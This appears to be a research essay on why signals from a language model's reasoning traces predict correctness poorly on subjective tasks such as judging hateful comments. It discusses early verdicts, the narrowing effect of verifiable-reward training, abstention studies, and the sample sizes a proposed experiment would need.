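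*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of emotions, found that reasoning helps. The researchers wrote 1,280 questions about short stories. In one story, Amy wants to attend a local state college, believes she can influence the admissions decision, and is rejected. A question might ask how she feels, or give her feelings and ask which college she wanted. The researchers collected answers from 567 people, about 20 per question, and counted the most common answer as right.

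One study tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 with and without an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning raised agreement with the most common human answer by 6.9 percentage points on average. When GPT-4 had to infer what a character wanted, its agreement rose from 71% to 89%. Reasoning must have changed at least 6.9% of the answers on average, so the models had not decided on every answer before reasoning.

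The two studies may conflict because they used very different questions. In Gandhi and colleagues' stories, the answer often follows from combining stated facts. If Amy is joyful after getting into the state college and being turned down by a private one, she must have wanted the state college. The texts that Chochlakis and colleagues used rarely provide facts like these, and a reader often has to recognize the tone. Reasoning may therefore change verdicts when the answer can be worked out from stated facts, in which case early verdicts would be a problem for only some subjective tasks.

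Early commitment also occurs on objective tasks. Reasoning models often settle on an answer to a recall question near the start of the trace, yet some signals still predict whether that answer is right. The hidden states may already contain useful information before the model writes its first word, so early commitment should weaken signals in the written text more than signals in the hidden states.

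The test is to cut traces from subjective tasks at several points, force a verdict at each cut, and see when the verdict stops changing. One of the methods compared in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) treats an answer as settled once it appears three times in a row. That rule is too lenient for yes-or-no verdicts, because three coin flips all match a quarter of the time. Forcing ten verdicts at each cut would give a better estimate of when the verdict settles.

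Even a high match with the final verdict can be misleading. If a model calls 80% of comments hateful, two unrelated sets of its verdicts will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A 72% match before the model has written anything would then give a kappa of only 0.13, which is poor evidence that the verdict was already fixed.

The model also needs enough tokens to finish its original trace. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, *Committed Before Reasoning* at first found that reasoning reduced wrong answers. But 31 of the 35 reasoning responses with no clear answer had run out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096, every trace finished and the apparent benefit disappeared.

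Cutting a trace changes both what the model has written and how much computation it has done. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that experiments on reasoning should separate these two effects from each other and from changes in the hidden states. For the refugee comment, a researcher could replace the first half of a trace with meaningless text of the same length, or with the first half of a trace that reached the opposite verdict. If the model's verdict changes to match the inserted argument, the content of the trace matters.

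She would then match comments where the verdict settled immediately with comments where it changed during the trace, so that the model was equally consistent on both groups, and compare the signals between them. If trace length predicts correctness equally badly in both groups, early verdicts don't explain why it predicts badly.

### Training may teach models to settle on one answer

Verifiable-reward training gives a model no credit for recognising that other answers are plausible. To see what such a reward would do on a contested item, suppose a share *h* of annotators call a comment hateful and the model does so with probability *p*. If the model earns 1 for matching a randomly chosen annotator and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is

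$$ph+(1-p)(1-h)=(1-h)+p(2h-1).$$

With *h* at 0.6, always answering "hateful" earns 0.60 on average. Answering "hateful" 60% of the time, as the annotators do, earns only 0.52. Training would therefore push *p* towards 1. If the reward were instead the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's answer, the expected reward would be

$$h\log p+(1-h)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest when *p* equals *h*. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar contrast in mathematics. Models rewarded for correct answers had sharper probabilities, while models rewarded with log-probabilities kept some probability on every plausible answer.

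Other studies confirm that answers converge. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared 256 answers per question from two small Qwen models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The answers became less varied at every level of difficulty, and on hard questions the models often converged on a wrong answer. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found less variety even among correct solutions. On GSM8K, one of its measures of variety fell from 0.59 to 0.38 after a Qwen2.5 model was trained with GRPO.

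This could weaken several signals at once. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose token probabilities became more concentrated during such training were also worse calibrated. If all of a model's runs agreed on the verdict for every comment, agreement among samples would predict correctness no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

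There is some evidence that the habit extends beyond mathematics. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline or qualify their answers when a question is unanswerable, rests on a false premise or depends on personal opinion. In one family of models, Tülu 3, abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages of training, which included preference training, then fell after the verifiable-reward stage.

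They also compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, although both had learned by imitating written traces, not directly from verifiable rewards. Their traces expressed more uncertainty than their answers. This gap is a problem for the explanation, because training may make the answer more definite while leaving useful signs of doubt in the trace.

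### Does reasoning hide that a question has no answer?

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested the effect of reasoning directly by giving seven models 31 questions that Bogdan considered to have no determinate answer and 14 control questions in arithmetic and probability. The right reply to each of the 31 was "cannot be determined". The prompts asked for anything from an immediate answer to about 15 steps of reasoning, and each model answered every question five times under each prompt.

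| Instruction | "Cannot be determined" on the 31 questions |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Up to 3 steps | 66.5% |
| About 7 steps | 64.7% |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Step by step, no limit | 62.1% |

Accuracy on the control questions was less than two points lower with reasoning than without it. Bogdan also specified the main analysis before collecting the data, and compared results by the instructions given to the models rather than by the length of their traces. Difficult questions can lengthen a trace, so a comparison by length could have mistaken an effect of difficulty for an effect of reasoning.

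The design doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that reasoning merely made models less willing to answer "cannot be determined." That answer was never correct on the control questions, so this reluctance would lower the models' score on the 31 questions without changing their score on the controls. To test this, Bogdan needed answerable questions that offered the same option. Most of the drop also came with the first few steps, and going from three steps to fifteen made little difference.

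The answer key is debatable too. Twenty of the 31 questions were forecasts, and a person can reasonably give a best guess about an uncertain future. One question in the pilot study defined an invented term, "fnobel", as a sequence in which

$$a_{k+1}\le a_k\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right),$$

then asked whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on was a fnobel of order 1. The sequence satisfies the condition at every step, so "yes" looks right, but Bogdan treated "cannot be determined" as the sign of good judgement. The main experiment also left out the ethical dilemmas, because scoring them required human judges.

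The effect was clear in three Qwen2.5 models, uncertain in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and reversed in the small model Phi-3.5. When Bogdan allowed the effect to differ between questions, the probability that it ran in the predicted direction fell to 0.935, just below the required 0.95. The experiment is fairly good evidence that asking some models to reason makes them commit to definite answers more often, but much weaker evidence that they become worse at recognising questions that have no definite answer. It provides no direct evidence about verifiable-reward training, since it included no models trained specifically to reason.

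### Separating the reward from the training questions

Models may learn to answer rather than decline because all their training questions have answers, regardless of how they are rewarded. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models on competition mathematics problems. Every problem had a solution, so saying "I don't know" never earned a reward. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 8% of the unanswerable problems in one test.

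The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. With this training, it declined 85% of the unanswerable problems in the same test. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training, even though the added problems were all mathematical. Two of the other models improved by similar amounts, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by a few points, and by up to ten on one small competition set.

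*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different change to the reward, favoring efficient reasoning, can also help models abstain. Verifiable rewards therefore don't have to produce models that always commit to an answer. But anyone who checks an unanswerable mathematics problem can see that information is missing, whereas people may disagree about the refugee comment even when they have all the information.

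To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers need models that differ only in the reward. The pairs in Ni and colleagues' study of human disagreement also differed in other ways. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts. The reward came from checking the final answer for some copies and from a preference model, which scores a response by how much people are likely to prefer it, for others.

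| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Competition mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects | Preference model | 78.6 | 47.8 |

Yin and colleagues measured the models' performance but not how well any signal predicted their errors. The next step is to compute trace signals for each version on both objective and subjective items. If verifiable rewards cause the gap, it should be wider in the versions trained with an answer check.

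For this test, the questions from many subjects provide a stronger contrast between the two rewards than competition mathematics does. On competition mathematics, the two rewards produced models with similar scores, perhaps because the preference model also favours correct solutions, so we would learn little from finding no difference between those models. A further version trained with an answer check and some unanswerable problems would show how much the result depends on the questions.

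Researchers also need to count final verdicts, because the explanation concerns convergence among final answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes variety among final answers from uncertainty about individual tokens. A model may phrase its argument differently in every run and still always conclude that the refugee comment is hateful.

### The signal may only show what the model believes

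Lu's experiment on conflicts between correctness and self-judgement suggests that some probes mainly detect whether a model endorses its own answer. On mathematics, that can still be useful. Suppose a model endorses 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A signal that is 1 for endorsed answers and 0 for the rest has an AUROC of

$$\frac12+\frac{0.8-0.3}{2}=0.75.$$

On contested comments, the same model might endorse 80% of the verdicts that match the answer key and 70% of those that don't. The AUROC would drop to 0.55, even though the signal detects endorsement perfectly in both cases. If this explanation is right, signals should predict the model's own judgement equally well on both kinds of task, but predict correctness much less well on the subjective one.

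This explanation is hard to distinguish from the possibility that the answer key reflects the wrong people's judgments. Scoring answers against keys from several communities can test that possibility, but it can't show whether the signal also contains information about correctness beyond what the model believes. The explanation also doesn't cover every signal, since trace length may mostly reflect how difficult the question is.

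A within-question test on subjective items would help. A researcher could sample 20 traces about each comment and keep the comments that received both verdicts. The answer key gives each comment a single label, so the traces about a comment that end in "hateful" are either all right or all wrong. If 15 of the 20 end in "hateful", a signal of the model's belief will tend to be higher for those 15, whether or not that label is correct.

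She should therefore calculate the within-question AUROC separately for comments where the model's usual verdict matches the answer key and comments where it conflicts. A signal that tracks the model's belief might score 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, while one that tracks correctness should stay above 0.5 in both.

The overall average can hide this difference. The belief signal averages 0.62 if the model's usual verdict matches the key on 80% of items, but 0.52 if it matches on 55%, even though the signal works the same way in both cases.

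The test needs equal numbers of comments for each verdict in the answer key. Otherwise, a signal that always favours "hateful" could look informative. The test also leaves out comments on which the model's verdict never changes. The researcher could supply both verdicts for those comments and ask the model to judge each, but she would then be studying how the model responds to a supplied verdict rather than the trace that leads to its own.

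### One experiment for all the explanations

Researchers could vary the type of task, the noise in the marks and the training within one experiment to separate these causes from scoring effects. They could ask a model a factual question about each comment and also ask it to judge whether the comment is hateful. They could also train two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, rewarding one with an answer check and the other with a preference model.

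To test the effect of noise, the researchers would start with comments on which at least 18 of 20 annotators agree, and match the factual questions to them in difficulty. They would mark all the answers twice, once with the clean key and once with 20% of the marks flipped at random. This gives eight conditions from four sets of answers, without new model runs.

If half the answers are right, then under the noise formula a true AUROC of 0.75 should fall to 0.65 and a gap of 0.05 to 0.03. Once the researchers have confirmed that the noise has this effect, they can add contested comments, each marked by one annotator. A larger fall than the annotators' disagreement can explain would suggest that something in the model also contributes.

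| Cause of the gap | With clean marks | Further result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the marks | No gap | A gap on contested comments, no larger than disagreement can explain |
| Errors that don't disrupt the trace | Gap remains | A checkable rubric narrows it |
| Early verdicts | Gap remains | It is concentrated in items whose verdict never changes |
| Verifiable rewards | Gap remains | It is wider after training with an answer check |
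| Signals of belief | Gap remains | The signals predict the model's own judgement equally well on both tasks |

The researchers must choose the signals, their formulas and their directions before they see the results. Otherwise they could try many signals and report whichever shows the largest gap by chance. They should also state in advance which result would count against each explanation, as Bogdan did for the main hypothesis in *Free Energy Heuristics*.

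The number of answers needed depends on how precisely they can measure AUROC. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of *A*, with *n*₊ right answers and *n*₋ wrong ones,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+n_-},$$

where

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

At an AUROC of 0.75, *Q*₁ is 0.600 and *Q*₂ is 0.643. With *n* right and *n* wrong answers, the squared standard error is about 0.118/*n*. For the difference between two independent arms of this size, such as the objective and subjective items, it is twice as large, about 0.236/*n*.

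An 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level requires the gap to be about 2.8 times its standard error. For a gap of 0.05, this means

$$n\approx\frac{0.236\times2.8^2}{0.05^2}\approx740.$$

Each arm therefore needs about 740 right and 740 wrong answers. Detecting a smaller gap of 0.027 around an AUROC of 0.65, roughly what Bhattacharyya and colleagues found for self-ratings, would take about 3,200 of each. Testing whether training changes the gap by 0.05 takes about 1,480 of each in each of the four sets of answers, because it involves comparing two gaps. Testing four signals with a correction for multiple tests would raise the 740 to about 1,050.

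These figures assume one answer per question. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so they add less information than the formula assumes. The within-question test needs its own set of repeated samples.

Equal numbers of right and wrong answers are also unrealistic, since a model that gets half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right does no better than chance. If the model is right 90% of the time, detecting the gap of 0.05 takes about 290 wrong answers and 2,620 right ones per arm. With 20 annotators for each comment, the subjective arm alone would require about 58,000 human judgements, plus those for comments discarded for lack of agreement. If the model were right 75% of the time, the total would fall to about 32,000.
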